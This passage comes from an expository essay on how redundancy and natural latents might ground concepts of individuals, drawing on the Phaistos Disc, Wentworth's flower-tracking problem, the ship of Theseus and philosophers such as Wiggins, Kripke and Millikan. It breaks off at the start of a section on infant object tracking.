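Here K(x, y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs both x and y. If a random block of 1,000 bits is written twice, each half needs a program of about 1,000 bits. A program for both halves is hardly longer, because it can print the block twice. The halves therefore share about 1,000 + 1,000 − 1,000 = 1,000 bits. Two unrelated random blocks of the same length would need 2,000 bits together and would share nothing.

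The disc contains a real example, a passage of twelve signs in three groups that appears twice on side A. Choosing one of 45 signs takes about 5.5 bits, so spelling out the passage takes about 66. An instruction to go back a certain distance and copy twelve signs takes about 16 bits, if the distance and the number of signs get 8 bits each. The second occurrence therefore takes about 50 fewer bits than the first. This calculation doesn't require a second disc, and the result is the same even for someone who knows the inscription by heart.

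### Two Solomonoff inductors in a bar

Wentworth and Lorell extend natural latents to this setting in *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*. A Solomonoff inductor is an idealised reasoner that predicts its observations by considering every program that could have produced them, giving more weight to shorter programs. In the story, one inductor enters a bar in a foreign country, points to another customer's unfamiliar drink and asks for "one of those". The bartender, also an inductor, points to a drawing on the menu to check, then brings a drink that matches what the customer expected. Wentworth and Lorell ask how the two can agree on which drinks count as "one of those" after so little communication.

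Their answer splits the description of each item into a common string, used for every item, and a private string for that item alone. The two conditions for a natural latent become conditions on length:

- **Mediation:** the common string and all the private strings together are about as short as any description of the whole collection.
- **Redundancy:** for each item, the common string and one private string are together about as short as any description of that item.

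A slightly more complicated string shows what the conditions rule out. Both halves begin with the same 1,000 random bits, and each ends with 500 random bits of its own. The table gives the number of bits needed with three choices of common string, ignoring small overheads.

| Common string | Both halves together (minimum 2,000) | First half alone (minimum 1,500) | Second half alone (minimum 1,500) |
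|---|---|---|---|
| The repeated block | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| The entire first half | 2,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Half of the repeated block | 2,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |

Only the repeated block reaches the minimum in every column. The first half fails redundancy because it includes 500 bits that don't help describe the second half. Half of the block fails mediation because the rest has to be written out twice. These are the same faults as remembering Alice's purple lines and forgetting some of her green ones, respectively.

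Wentworth and Lorell prove that if two agents each find a common string that satisfies both conditions, a short program can compute either string from the other. The proof follows the same steps as the probabilistic one, with program lengths in place of probabilities.

If the bar has several kinds of drink, both inductors also look for a way to sort them into groups so that each group has a natural latent and drinks in different groups share no information. If such a sorting exists, there is only one, because two drinks must be in the same group exactly when they share information. The customer picks out a group by pointing at a drink, and the bartender's description of that group carries nearly the same information as the customer's.

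The items in the proof don't have to be separate objects. They could be the two faces of the disc or two passages on one face. But the agents must start with the same items, already separated. Wentworth and Lorell call this the most egregious simplification in their drinks example. It matters less for the disc, because scholars can work from one transcription and the disc's maker drew the dividing lines.

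A reviewer of the post noted that it contains no rigorous example of such a latent and suggested making one by running a chosen program on several random strings. The program should then be a natural latent of the outputs. The reviewer also doubted that compression alone determines people's categories, because people care about some features more than others. For example, a customer who wants to stay sober will sort drinks by alcohol content even if another sorting compresses the data better.

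### What the algorithmic version gains and costs

Wentworth and Lorell regard the algorithmic version as their best current way around the problem of tiny mixtures. In the probabilistic version, Alice and Bob average over all the inscriptions they think possible, and they expect very different ones. In the algorithmic version, they both describe the inscription they actually have. If its second face copies its first, both of their shortest descriptions will use the repetition, even though Bob thought it unlikely. Differences between Alice's and Bob's starting assumptions only add to the error terms, so a disagreement of 50 bits adds roughly 50 bits of error rather than a million.

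Wentworth and Lorell let the agents' computer consult a database of background knowledge, and rely on it to explain why simple categories would exist in a complicated world. The single-sample problem returns if the database contains the disc's inscription, because a very short program could then copy the inscription from there, and the disc's two faces would again share almost no information. The agents must therefore leave the object itself out of their background knowledge, just as they had to go back to an earlier prior in the probabilistic version.

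A more practical difficulty is that no program can calculate K for every string. Compressing a string gives an upper limit, but no general method can show that a shorter program doesn't exist. Researchers therefore use computable substitutes, whose results depend on the details of the method. Zenil and Uthamacumaran tested theirs on the Arecibo message, a picture that astronomers broadcast into space in 1974 as 1,679 bits, to be arranged in rows of 23. The raw estimate of complexity was lowest for rows of 11. It was lowest for rows of 23 only after they corrected for the shape of the grid. They could tell which result was right because they already knew that the rows should be 23 bits long.

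K also depends on the choice of computer. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other with a fixed translating program, so the values of K on two computers differ by at most the length of the translator. That length is negligible for very long strings, but the disc's inscription takes only about 1,330 bits to encode sign by sign, and a translator can easily be longer. Neth (2022) notes in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that predictions based on different computers converge as more data comes in, but the Phaistos Disc provides no further data.

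In practice, the dependence matters less for simple repetition than for subtle patterns. "Copy the last passage" is a short instruction in any ordinary programming language, while a subtle pattern may save only a few bits.

### An inventory of signs

There is only one disc, but it has many impressions. The sign scholars call the plumed head appears 19 times. The impressions of a sign resemble one another because they come from one stamp, so the stamp's shape is close to a natural latent across them. The signs are kinds whose instances all happen to be on one object.

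Scholars can therefore list the signs without knowing what any of them means. This takes some judgement, because a few signs appear in more than one orientation and scholars count the rotated versions as one sign. The list is only partly redundant. Side A contains 35 of the 45 signs and side B contains 34. Of the 241 legible impressions, any one of 232 could be lost without removing a sign from the list, but the other nine are the only examples of their signs.

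The nine signs that appear only once also help to estimate how many of the script's signs are missing from the disc. If many signs appear only once, others probably don't appear at all. Biologists have the same problem when they survey species, and one of their standard estimates of the number missed is the square of the number seen once, divided by twice the number seen twice. Eight signs appear twice on the disc, so the estimate is 81/16, or about five missing signs.

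The estimate assumes that the impressions are independent, and copied passages violate this. Three of the eight signs that appear twice do so only because a whole group of signs recurs. If each distinct group is counted once, 207 impressions remain, in which twelve signs appear once and six appear twice. This raises the estimate to 144/12 = 12 missing signs. Since this method tends to underestimate, the full script probably had at least 50 signs and quite possibly more than 57.

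The order of the signs is also far from random. Of the 17 impressions of a sign that resembles a shield, 13 come directly after a plumed head. Zenil and Uthamacumaran measured how well each sign predicts its neighbour. Some apparent dependence is inevitable in such a short text, because 45 signs allow 2,025 pairs and the disc has only 181 adjacent pairs within groups. After controlling for the positions that signs tend to occupy, they still found 0.714 bits of mutual information.

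*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* happens to give the same figure, 0.714 bits, for a fair coin toss and a copy of it that has a 10 percent chance of being replaced by a fresh toss. The dependence is therefore substantial. But as that post stresses, mutual information measures how much two variables share without showing that any single thing carries it. Neighbouring signs could be predictable because of spelling rules, or because the maker stamped a fixed title before many names.

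In another test, Zenil and Uthamacumaran used the patterns on one face to predict where the dividing lines fall on the other. They scored the predictions by how often a real boundary ranked above a place without one. The scores were 0.76 and 0.86, while guessing would score 0.5. Some rules for grouping signs can therefore be learned from either face, as the redundancy condition requires.

### Why the disc cannot be read

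Although the signs and their patterns are known, no one can read the disc. In 1949 the mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how much text a codebreaker needs, and his reasoning helps to explain why.

In a simple substitution cipher, the sender replaces each letter with another according to a secret key. Lin (2024) calculates these figures for English in *Revisiting Unicity Distance*. There are 26! possible keys, or about 2^88.4. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry 4.7 bits, but English is so predictable that each carries only about 1.5. Shannon called the difference of 3.2 bits per letter the redundancy of the language. Redundancy in this sense measures how predictable text is (for example, "u" usually follows "q"), and is distinct from the redundancy condition for latents.

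A wrong key turns a message of N letters into gibberish, which looks like English with a probability of about 2^(−3.2N). The expected number of wrong keys that produce a plausible message is therefore

2^(88.4 − 3.2N)

For 20 letters this is over 20 million. It falls to about one at 88.4/3.2 ≈ 28 letters, which is the unicity distance. With much more text than that, a codebreaker who finds a sensible reading can be confident that it is right.

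Lin tested the formula on passages from six novels and found that more than 99 percent were already identifiable at 18 letters, so the formula is only a rough guide. Lin also proved that a substitution cipher reveals only which positions hold the same letter. "EYE" and "DID" have the same pattern, so the coded word alone cannot show which one was written. Codebreakers do better with longer messages because they know which patterns English sentences have.

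A unique message can therefore be readable. *The Solution of the Zodiac Killer's 340-Character Cipher* (2024) is about a coded message from an American serial killer. The computer scientist Joachim von zur Gathen calculated a unicity distance of at most 152 characters for its cipher. The message has 340, so the solution is the only plausible one for that type of cipher. The solvers had only one message, but they knew English from countless other texts.

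The unknown language is a bigger obstacle than the disc's length. If the disc were in a known language, with 45 signs for 45 known syllables and 2 bits of Shannon's redundancy per sign, the key would contain log2(45!) ≈ 186 bits, so 93 of the disc's 241 signs would be enough to determine it. But nobody knows even whether the signs stand for syllables, and without a known language nobody can tell a sensible reading from gibberish, so the redundancy can't be calculated.

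A decipherer can fill the gap by making up words, but each free choice adds to the key. At 2 bits per sign, the disc can settle at most 482 bits of choices. Suppose the decipherer also picks a meaning for each of the 53 distinct groups from a list of 1,000. This adds about 530 bits to the 186 for the signs, bringing the key to about 716 bits, and about 2^234 wrong solutions would be expected to fit as well as the right one. Decipherers have read the inscription as a Greek funeral hymn and as a letter about land in Luwian, a language of ancient Anatolia.

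Algorithmic information doesn't help, because it is insensitive to what a decipherment has to determine. Swapping each sign for a different symbol changes K by at most the length of the instructions for the swap. Zenil and Uthamacumaran make the same point about reading the text backwards, and they distinguish recovering a text's organisation from deciphering it.

More specimens would not necessarily be enough. Archaeologists have catalogued thousands of objects inscribed with the signs of the ancient Indus civilisation, typically with fewer than five signs each, but there is no accepted reading of them. Several researchers have argued that the signs record a language, based on statistics such as how predictable neighbouring signs are. *On the Non-Specificity of Statistical Measures Used in Script Decipherment* (2026) uses a counterexample to show that such results are not specific enough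 to identify a language, though they may still be some evidence for one.

Repetition within a single object can thus replace repetition across objects for learning how the object's parts relate to one another. It can't show how those parts relate to anything else, which we need to know to work out what a text means or where it came from. Early scholars doubted that the disc came from Crete because few of its signs resembled known Cretan ones. Opinion shifted after excavators at Phaistos found a seal impression in 1955 and a bowl in 1965, both with a mark almost identical to one of the disc's signs.

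## A growing flower, a rebuilt ship and a duplicated object: identity through change and copying

The Moon and the Phaistos Disc hardly change, so anyone who examines either one twice finds the same shape. Most things are less stable. A rosebud opens, wilts and replaces most of its molecules, yet its owner still regards it as one flower. If repetition across times explains the concept of that flower, something about the flower must recur, and it is not obvious what.

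### Following one flower through a simulation

Wentworth turned this into a programming problem in *Pointing to a Flower* (2020). Suppose a computer simulates a garden molecule by molecule, and a user draws a boundary around one flower at the start. The program then has to track the flower without help. At any later moment, it should draw a box around the flower, produce a picture of it without the background, and list the particles inside it. It has to keep working as molecules enter and leave the flower, as the flower moves, grows and wilts, and when other flowers look much the same. It may return an error once the flower has rotted away.

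Wentworth considers six simple definitions and finds a counterexample to each.

| "The flower" means | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| The molecules inside the boundary at the start | The flower replaces most of its molecules |
| Whatever is inside that boundary later | The flower can move |
| Whatever looks like the original contents | The flower blooms and wilts, and other flowers look similar |
| One case of a recurring pattern, found by clustering | There may be no other flowers |
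| A dense region connected in space and time with the original one | Someone can dunk the flower in a bucket of water |
| Cell contents with the original DNA, plus anything within a few microns | Expansion microscopy can burst the cells |

The bucket is a problem because water is about as dense as a flower, so the dense region then includes the water. In expansion microscopy, researchers embed tissue in a gel and make it swell so that fine details are easier to see. Wentworth thinks the swollen flower is still the same flower, even if its cells have burst. He adds that a definition based on DNA wouldn't work for clones or anything that isn't alive.

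The clustering definition treats a singular concept as a by-product of a kind concept. Wentworth rejects it because people can recognise a strange object that resembles nothing they have seen before.

His own definition relies on information that travels. Call the variables inside the boundary X, the variables far away Y, and everything in between Z. Random motion in Z wipes out most of the detail in X before it reaches Y, and only a summary, f(X), gets through. The flower's outer shape is part of the summary, because it affects insects, air currents and the eyes of onlookers. The arrangement of the cells inside usually isn't. (Wentworth later argued, in *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, that redundancy picks out the same information as this test of what survives over a distance.)

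The boundary extends through time as well as space, so the program has to choose among many possible paths that begin at the user's outline. Suppose it takes 100 bits to describe the flower's appearance and 10,000 bits to describe its lasting internal structure. If the boundary follows the flower, f(X) contains about 100 bits. If the boundary stays behind when the flower moves, the early flower is inside it and the later flower is far away. The cells keep roughly the same arrangement, so the inside and the outside share 10,000 bits of internal detail, and f(X) has to include them all.

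Wentworth therefore proposes that the true boundary is at a local minimum of the information in f(X), where any small shift would increase that information. The minimum has to be local because a boundary around the whole garden would leave nothing far away, reducing the information in f(X) to zero.

This is an unusual use of redundancy. Anyone can read a gear's rotation speed from the outside, but the detail that connects the flower's moments is mostly hidden from observers, even though it repeats from one moment to the next. Wentworth's definition requires only that observers expect the detail to stay roughly the same, which they can do without knowing it. Someone who passes the same flower on two days, for example, expects its veins to be in roughly the same places on both days without ever having mapped them.

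### Petals, halves and missing cells

Wentworth did not implement the proposal. He suggested trying it first on a simulated wave. A wave moves, changes shape and passes through new particles, but takes much less computation to simulate than a flower. In the meantime, he and his readers tested the proposal on imaginary cases.

Perfect knowledge causes the same problem here as it did for the diameter of the Phaistos Disc. If an observer knows where every molecule will be, the flower's states at different times share no mutual information. Wentworth's answer is to require f(X) to also predict what would happen far away if someone interfered with the flower. Causes still operate in a world without uncertainty, though he admits that he has only sketched how this requirement would work.

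Another problem is that a boundary enclosing every particle that touches the flower would let even less information escape. Wentworth would prevent this by adding the boundary's own complexity to the total.

One reader asked how the program could determine whether the user meant the flower or one of its petals. Wentworth replied that a boundary around a petal is probably another local minimum, but it doesn't match the outline the user drew. The outline is enough for the program to pick out the flower, but people usually point with a finger, which doesn't provide an outline.

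The north half of the flower and a particular cubic metre of air are different cases. If someone points at a cubic metre of air and asks five minutes later where it is, the answer could be the same place, wherever the same molecules have gone, or wherever the wind would have carried it. Wentworth thinks this supports his view, because he knows of no culture that has a word for such things. He allows that a culture might have one if, for example, the north half of a flower got more sun and so carried information that people wanted. The objects people recognise therefore depend partly on which distant things they want to predict.

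The proposal also accepts some very odd objects. A reader suggested the flower except for one particular cell, and Wentworth agreed that this would pass. He pointed out that people can follow such an object once somebody describes it, even if they would never think of it themselves. This is true, but it means that the local minima are things people could keep track of, and people have concepts for far fewer things than that.

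Another reader suspected that the brain uses recurring patterns and can combine them, so that someone who had never seen a rubber wine glass would recognise one immediately. Wentworth replied that the two accounts are compatible, because when the brain groups similar glimpses it is inferring their hidden cause, which is the flower's lasting structure. The reader accepted this for physical objects but noted that words such as "running" and "cold" refer to recurring patterns without any lasting structure.

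### One error in a hundred

All of this assumes that the flower's internal structure lasts. A flower lives for a few weeks, but an oak can live for centuries and has little in common with the seedling it once was. A simple model shows how fast shared information disappears when each moment is a slightly faulty copy of the one before.

Take a single bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. From each moment to the next it has a 1 percent chance of flipping. Two moments n steps apart disagree with probability

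p = (1 − 0.98^n) / 2

because each step multiplies the gap between the chance of agreement and the chance of disagreement by 0.98. The mutual information between the two moments is

1 + p log2(p) + (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

| Steps apart | Chance that the moments agree | Information they share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.92 bits |
| 10 | 91% | 0.56 bits |
| 50 | 68% | 0.10 bits |
| 100 | 57% | 0.01 bits |

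Neighbouring moments share nearly everything and distant ones share almost nothing. Now consider what a natural latent for all 101 moments would have to contain. Mediation requires it to explain why neighbours agree, so it needs at least 0.92 bits. Redundancy requires an observer to be able to work it out from the first moment alone or from the last moment alone. If the observer is left with a bits of uncertainty in one case and b bits in the other, the latent can contain at most

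0.01 + a + b

bits. The reason is that whatever the first moment reveals about the latent is either available from the last moment too, in which case it is part of the 0.01 bits they share, or else counts towards b. Both requirements can hold only if a + b is about 0.91 or more. For a latent meant to explain a single bit, that is a very large error, so in the strong sense no latent spans the history.

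The weak form of redundancy gives a different result if the latent is the complete history of the bit. Mediation holds trivially, and the history passes the weak test because someone who missed one moment could almost always fill it in from the moments on either side. The remaining uncertainty averages only about 0.02 bits, or 0.08 bits for the first or last moment. But an observer who sees only one moment can't work out the history, and it is hard to call something a concept of the oak if nobody can apply it without watching the tree for its whole life.

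Wentworth proved a more general result in *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Each step can lose information about the original message but never add any, and the amount can't fall below zero, so it must eventually level off. After that, each step passes on what remains almost perfectly, so over long distances information is either nearly intact or gone. A commenter found the mathematics close to a tautology and noted that it provides no method for finding the quantities that survive.

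Making two copies each time, instead of one, is a way around the losses. Wentworth illustrates this with string. He cuts two pieces to match the length of a first piece, throws the first away, cuts two more to match each of those, and so on. If he had made only one copy each time, the typical error after 100 rounds would be ten times that of a single cut. With two copies, the typical error in the average length of all the pieces never exceeds that of a single cut.

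Similarly, repetition across parts can preserve the bit's repetition across times. Suppose each moment holds three copies, and after every step a majority vote resets all three. The vote is wrong only if at least two copies flip in the same step, which happens about 3 times in 10,000. Moments 100 steps apart then share 0.81 bits instead of 0.01.

Nearly every cell of a plant has a copy of the genome and repairs damage to it, so the genome is a much better candidate than the plant's shape for a latent that spans the plant's whole life. But the plant's clones share the same genome. The heavy copying that preserves information also makes it less useful for identifying an individual.

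### The ship of Theseus

The puzzle of the ship of Theseus has the same structure. The Athenians kept the ship for centuries and replaced its planks as they rotted. Suppose it had 100 planks and they replaced one each year, always choosing the oldest. The ships of years 0 and 60 would have 40 planks in common, as would the ships of years 60 and 120, but the ships of years 0 and 120 would have none in common.

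Sharing planks is therefore not transitive, but identity is. If the ship in year 0 is the same ship as the one in year 60, and that is the same ship as the one in year 120, then the ships in years 0 and 120 are also the same. So the ship at two moments can't be the same ship because of the planks it shares between them, however many there are. It could be the same ship because of a chain of overlaps, since year 0 is connected to year 120 by steps that each preserve 99 planks out of 100.

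Unlike the ship's wood, its geometry barely changes if the shipwrights copy the shape of each plank accurately, and an observer could work it out from the ship in any year. The geometry is then a natural latent across the ship's whole history but, like the wooden chair's geometry, it doesn't distinguish the original from a replica.

The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes made the puzzle harder by imagining that someone collects the discarded planks and puts them back together. Now there are two ships, and a chain leads back from each to the original. They can't both be the original, since they are different ships.

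Readers asked Wentworth about both versions. He agreed that gradual replacement leaves the same ship. For the reassembled planks, he said several boundaries are admissible and the choice depends on what counts as far away. The wood keeps its internal structure when moved, but the nails may end up in different places and the pitch on the hull is new. Someone who wants to predict things that depend on the wood will follow the planks, but someone interested in how the pieces fit together may not. If the ship were restored down to the last molecule, it would be the same ship under the definition.

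Wentworth gave similar answers about a bacterium that divides in two. One reader, who had raised the case of a teleported flower, wanted the program to return "not applicable" in such situations. Wentworth replied that a question can lack a single correct answer even when there is a correct method for approaching it. His method gives several answers mostly in cases that people also find puzzling. This is some evidence for the method, but it comes from a handful of examples that he worked through by intuition rather than calculation.

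### "The same what?"

The British philosopher David Wiggins argues instead that these cases are puzzling because the question is incomplete. In *Identity and Spatio-Temporal Continuity* (1967) he defends the rule that when somebody says that a is the same as b, one should ask "the same what?" The answer should be a sortal concept, one that picks out a kind of thing and determines how to trace its members through space and time. "Ship" and "human being" are sortal concepts, but "brown thing" is not, because it doesn't determine whether a brown chair, its seat and its surface count as one thing or three.

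Wiggins discusses Cleopatra's Needle, an Egyptian obelisk in London. Suppose that the city's fogs wear the stone away and repairers fill the gaps with concrete until no stone is left. It seems to be the same landmark but not the same stone. In another example, a brick church falls to ruin and the parish rebuilds it in freestone to a modern design. It keeps neither its form nor its materials, only its relation to the parishioners.

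Wiggins argues that identity is not relative, so if a is a stone and is the same landmark as b, it must also be the same stone as b. His main premise is Leibniz's Law, which holds that if a and b are the same thing, whatever is true of one is true of the other. Since a is a stone, a is the same stone as a. If a is also the same landmark as b, then by Leibniz's Law b is the same stone as a too.

Wiggins must therefore describe the obelisk differently. In the similar case of a clay statue, he says that the statue is made of the lump of clay but is not identical to it. On this view the landmark was never identical to the stone, and the two occupied the same place for a while. Critics find it odd that, if the statue and the lump are two solid objects weighing ten pounds each, the scales show ten pounds rather than twenty.

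If Wiggins is right, repetition across times can't fully explain a singular concept. In the copying model, someone had to choose which bit to follow. The relevant information is about material for a stone, place and use for a landmark, and perhaps the congregation for a parish church. The redundancy criterion can measure how well each sort of information lasts, but on Wiggins's view the observer needs a kind concept to know which sort matters.

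Michael Ayers, another British philosopher, holds that people can follow a solid body without any such concept, because its parts stick together and move as a unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wiggins, Substances, and Sortals* presents his view alongside the example of a sword-stick, a walking stick with a blade hidden inside. Its owner removes the blade and fills the hollow with resin. It is no longer a sword but seems to be the same walking stick, so whether one object has survived depends on which of the two sortal concepts is applied.

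Wiggins replied in private correspondence that the sword-stick ceases to exist and a walking stick takes its place. The encyclopedia's entry calls this ad hoc. It suggests a compromise that keeps Wiggins's argument from Leibniz's Law but accepts any concept that picks out a unified body, including "lump" or "piece", as an answer to the question "the same what?" This seems right for sticks and stones, but it helps less with the rebuilt church, which was not always a unified body.

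In *Why and How Not to Be a Sortalist about Thought*, Goodman (2012) separates two claims that both sides of the debate tend to conflate. The first is that a thing's kind determines what it takes for that thing to survive. The second is that nobody can think about a particular thing without classifying it. She leaves the first claim open and rejects the second.

She gives everyday counterexamples. Someone who sees a shape behind the leaves in a garden can wonder what it is. If thinking about the shape required a correct sortal concept, they could not wonder this until they already knew the answer. They might also mistake a statue for a man sitting very still, and their false belief would still be about the statue. If one walker sees a frightened rabbit where another sees a ball of white wool, they can disagree only because they are thinking about the same object.

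Goodman accepts that some principle has to determine whether a person is thinking of the statue, its left arm or its front surface. The problem of the flower and the petal arises again here, for someone who points without drawing an outline. She argues that perception already contains the principle. Human attention picks out whole objects that hold together and move along continuous paths, and experiments suggest that infants track objects this way before they use concepts such as "cup" or "dog".

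Wentworth's definition supports Ayers and Goodman on this point, since the program can follow the flower without classifying it as a flower. Wiggins's question returns only when more than one boundary is admissible, as with the reassembled ship. In those cases "same ship" and "same timber" refer to different boundaries, and anyone who wants an answer has to say which one they mean.

### Two things exactly alike

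Duplicates are difficult because they share too much with each other, whereas the objects discussed so far shared too little with their own pasts. If two balls of the same make have no visible differences, a complete description of one is also a complete description of the other. When someone picks one up, identifying which ball it is takes one bit of information, which the description doesn't provide. With a million identical cans, the missing information is about 20 bits.

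Ordinary duplicates probably do differ in some way. *The Identity of Indiscernibles* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two soft drink cans straight from the factory, one of which may have an extra atom. But people tell the cans apart by their positions, one on the left and the other on the right, rather than by that atom.

Including location therefore looks like a simple fix. The criterion applies to whatever variables the observer includes in the model, and position can be one of them. A can's position, like the Moon's, is redundantly encoded in the light it scatters. No two cans share a position, so it provides all 20 missing bits.

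But objects move, so an observer who looks away has to assume that the ball on the left is still the one that was there before. Suppose that each time she looks away, there is a 1 percent chance that someone swaps the two balls. The calculation is the same as for the copied bit. After looking away ten times, she has 0.56 bits of information about which ball is which, and after a hundred times she has 0.01, even if she can see both balls clearly.

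Including history in the model would restore the missing bit, since only one of the balls was on the left at the beginning. But if the balls are exactly alike, examining one won't reveal where it was last week. That information exists only in the surroundings, for example in a camera's footage or in the memory of someone who watched throughout. The redundancy condition can hold across several such records, but it fails if the ball itself counts as one of the parts.

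### Black's spheres

The philosopher Max Black described a case in which location doesn't help either. *The Identity of Indiscernibles* (Black, 1952) is a dialogue about whether two things can have all their properties in common. In it, Black imagines a universe that contains only two iron spheres, each a mile in diameter, with the same temperature, colour and composition.

One speaker objects that the spheres are in different places. The other replies that, in an otherwise empty universe, the places differ only in which sphere occupies them. Each sphere is at the same distance from a sphere exactly like itself, so a description of its position also fits the other. The first speaker then tries to name one of them, and the second asks which. A visitor could enter the universe and call the sphere on the left Castor, but the universe would then no longer be symmetrical. Similarly, to name a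 spider in a garden, someone has to catch it or describe it in a way that fits no other spider.

Black extends the example to a fuller universe in which everything on one side of a central point has an exact counterpart on the other, with two battles of Waterloo and two Napoleons surrendering at the same moment.

Black aimed this example at the principle that no two things can be exactly alike. It is a weaker objection to a theory of concepts. The redundancy criterion can't provide a concept of one sphere as opposed to the other, but nobody could have such a concept, because nothing distinguishes the two. The example does show that counting things is different from singling them out. The second speaker points out that two similar magnetic poles produce a characteristic field, from which someone could tell that there are two without being able to examine them separately.

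The example also shows that the repair, which uses location to explain the concept of a particular ball, assumes that people already have singular concepts of some other things. Philosophers call a property pure if it doesn't involve any particular object. Being next to a tower is pure, while being next to the Eiffel Tower is not. In a symmetrical universe, an object and its twin share all their pure properties. Location separates ordinary duplicates only because people describe it by reference to particular things, such as this table or the observer's own left hand.

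### Anchors and names

Peter Strawson, an Oxford philosopher, argued in *Individuals* (1959) that people do have a starting point. *Transcendental response*, a 2022 course handout on his argument, gives the example of Gustav Mahler, described as the composer of a certain Sixth Symphony, the husband of Alma, and an Austrian who died in 1911. However long the description, a distant part of the universe might contain another man who fits it. Strawson called this possibility massive reduplication, and no description made up of pure properties can rule it out.

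According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson*, Strawson held that every successful description leads back to something the speaker currently perceives. A person who hears a symphony playing can think of Mahler as the composer of *that* music, which rules out a duplicate of him elsewhere. Someone can think of King James I as the man who came to the throne in 1603 because that date is a certain number of years before now. People place everything else in a single framework of space and time around their present surroundings, and to maintain it as they move about, they must keep recognising the same objects and places.

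The anchor also has weaknesses. The orchestra might play Mahler's symphony so badly that it happens to match another composer's piece. The handout raises the question of which composer the listener would then have in mind, and suggests that pointing often needs a description to make clear what the person is pointing at.

The translation theorem for natural latents depends on such an anchor without stating it. Alice and Bob must first agree on the two observables, X1 and X2. If these are two views of a ball on this table, Alice and Bob have already picked out a particular table. If Bob were on a duplicate Earth looking at a duplicate ball, every probability in his model would match Alice's and each could compute the other's latent, but they would be thinking about different balls. The theorem guarantees that their concepts carry the same information, but whether those concepts are about the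 same object depends on how Alice and Bob are connected to the world.

The American philosopher Saul Kripke made this kind of connection central to his account of names. As Holton (2005) summarises it, a name begins with an initial baptism and then passes from speaker to speaker, and each new speaker intends to refer to whoever the previous one referred to. The speaker doesn't need to know anything that identifies the person. In Kripke's example, someone who has heard of the physicist Richard Feynman but would have trouble distinguishing him from another physicist, Murray Gell-Mann, still refers to Feynman when they say "Feynman".

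Kripke's chain resembles the copied bit, except that what people believe about Feynman can degrade at every step until distant speakers share almost no information about him. The name survives because listeners easily correct small errors in a familiar word, and it still refers to the same man because of the chain itself. To find out whom a speaker meant, an investigator would have to trace the chain backwards, because the answer may not be in anything the speaker believes.

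Adding location and history to the variables therefore works for balls, cans and flowers as long as someone keeps track of them or the surroundings preserve a record. It doesn't explain how a concept first gets attached to one thing. For that, Strawson relies on perception and Kripke on a causal history, and neither is information repeated across the object's parts.

### More Mama, more milk, more mouse

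Ruth Millikan, an American philosopher, thinks it is a mistake to treat concepts of individuals as a special problem, as this discussion has done so far. In *A common structure for concepts of individuals, stuffs, and real kinds* (1998), she argues that the concepts of Mama, milk and mouse all involve the same kind of ability, which is to recognise something again in order to gather information about it and use that information later.

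Someone who discovers once that Xavier knows Greek can rely on this at the next meeting. Someone who discovers that a cat eats fish can expect the same of cats in general, and someone who slips on ice will be careful around other ice. Millikan calls something a "substance" if people can learn something from one encounter with it that holds in others, and there is a reason why it holds. Red squares don't qualify, because someone who sees one learns nothing about the next except what follows from being red and square.

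Which information is reliable depends on the substance. Xavier's eye colour carries over from one meeting to the next, but whether he is asleep does not. Cats have the same organs but different coats. To have a concept of a substance, a person needs some idea of which questions make sense to ask about it. For instance, one can ask how tall Mama is, but not how tall gold is.

Millikan denies that a concept contains a definition. People recognise family members by face, voice, footsteps, handwriting and clothes. Any of these can mislead, and none determines whom the concept is about. When Millikan's mother was three, her father came home without his beard and she insisted that he was Uncle Albert. Her mistake doesn't imply that "Uncle Albert" meant both men to her, only that she was not yet good at recognising either of them.

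The redundancy criterion can be applied to Millikan's account by treating each encounter as a part. Information that carries over from one encounter to another is then redundant across them. Millikan also requires that there be a reason it carries over, which is similar to mediation, since a common cause explains why the encounters agree. Encounters with the same Mama play the same role as encounters with different mice, so a singular concept needs no special treatment.

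Paul Bloom, a psychologist, objected in *Different structures for concepts of individuals, stuffs, and real kinds* (1998) that even infants treat an individual differently from a kind, and that animals have good reasons to do so as well. A child who has lost its mother, for example, is looking for that particular person. Millikan answered in *With Enemies Like These, I Don't Need Friends* that her view, properly understood, is compatible with the evidence about infants. A child can use the same ability to recognise and learn about both individuals and kinds, and still know that there is only one Mama but many mice. However, redundancy across encounters doesn't explain how the child knows this.

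In a more recent essay, *Unicepts* (2025), Millikan replaces shared concepts with unicepts. Each unicept belongs to one person and links everything that person has stored about one thing. It is about whatever the person has actually been getting information from. This account handles duplicates much as Kripke's handles names. Alice's unicept is about the ball on her table because her information came from that ball, not from its twin on another Earth.

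Alice can also be mistaken about how many balls she has been watching. If there are two identical balls, her unicept is about both, and Millikan calls it equivocal. Alice might never find out, because whatever she learned about the size and bounce of one ball would hold for the other. Her predictions would succeed, and the latent across her encounters would look natural. She would be wrong only about things that differ between the balls, such as a new scratch on one of them or its current location.

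Millikan's account also shows that the decay of information along a chain affects kinds as well as individuals. Papineau (2002), discussing her work, distinguishes substances whose instances have a common inner nature from those that depend on history. Gold is of the first sort, since two samples resemble each other because of their atomic structure, no matter how far apart they are or which is older. Xavier is of the second sort, since he resembles yesterday's Xavier because he developed from him.

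Many biologists and philosophers would put species in the second group too. A dog is a dog because its parents were dogs, and each generation is a slightly imperfect copy of the one before. A dog's distant ancestors were not dogs, although no parent along the way differed much from its offspring. Living dogs have a lot in common because relatively few generations separate them from their shared ancestors.

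## A particular person: how infants, brains and language models learn individuals

Ruth Millikan thinks that babies learn about Mama and about mice with the same ability. Psychologists can't observe a baby's concepts directly, but they can test a skill that any concept of an individual requires. The skill is judging whether something the baby sees now is the same thing it lost sight of earlier. Information that repeats across sightings of an individual is useful only to a learner who has grouped the right sightings together.

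### A duck and a ball behind one screen

Xu and Carey (1996), in *Infants' Metaphysics*, tested this skill with toys on a puppet stage. Babies tend to look longer at outcomes that surprise them, so looking times can show how many toys a baby expected to find.

In the first experiment, twelve 10-month-olds saw two screens with a gap between them. A toy came out from the far side of the left screen and went back, and then an identical toy did the same on the right. Nothing crossed the gap. When the experimenter removed the screens, the babies looked longer if there was only one toy. They seemed to have worked out from the paths alone that there must be two toys.

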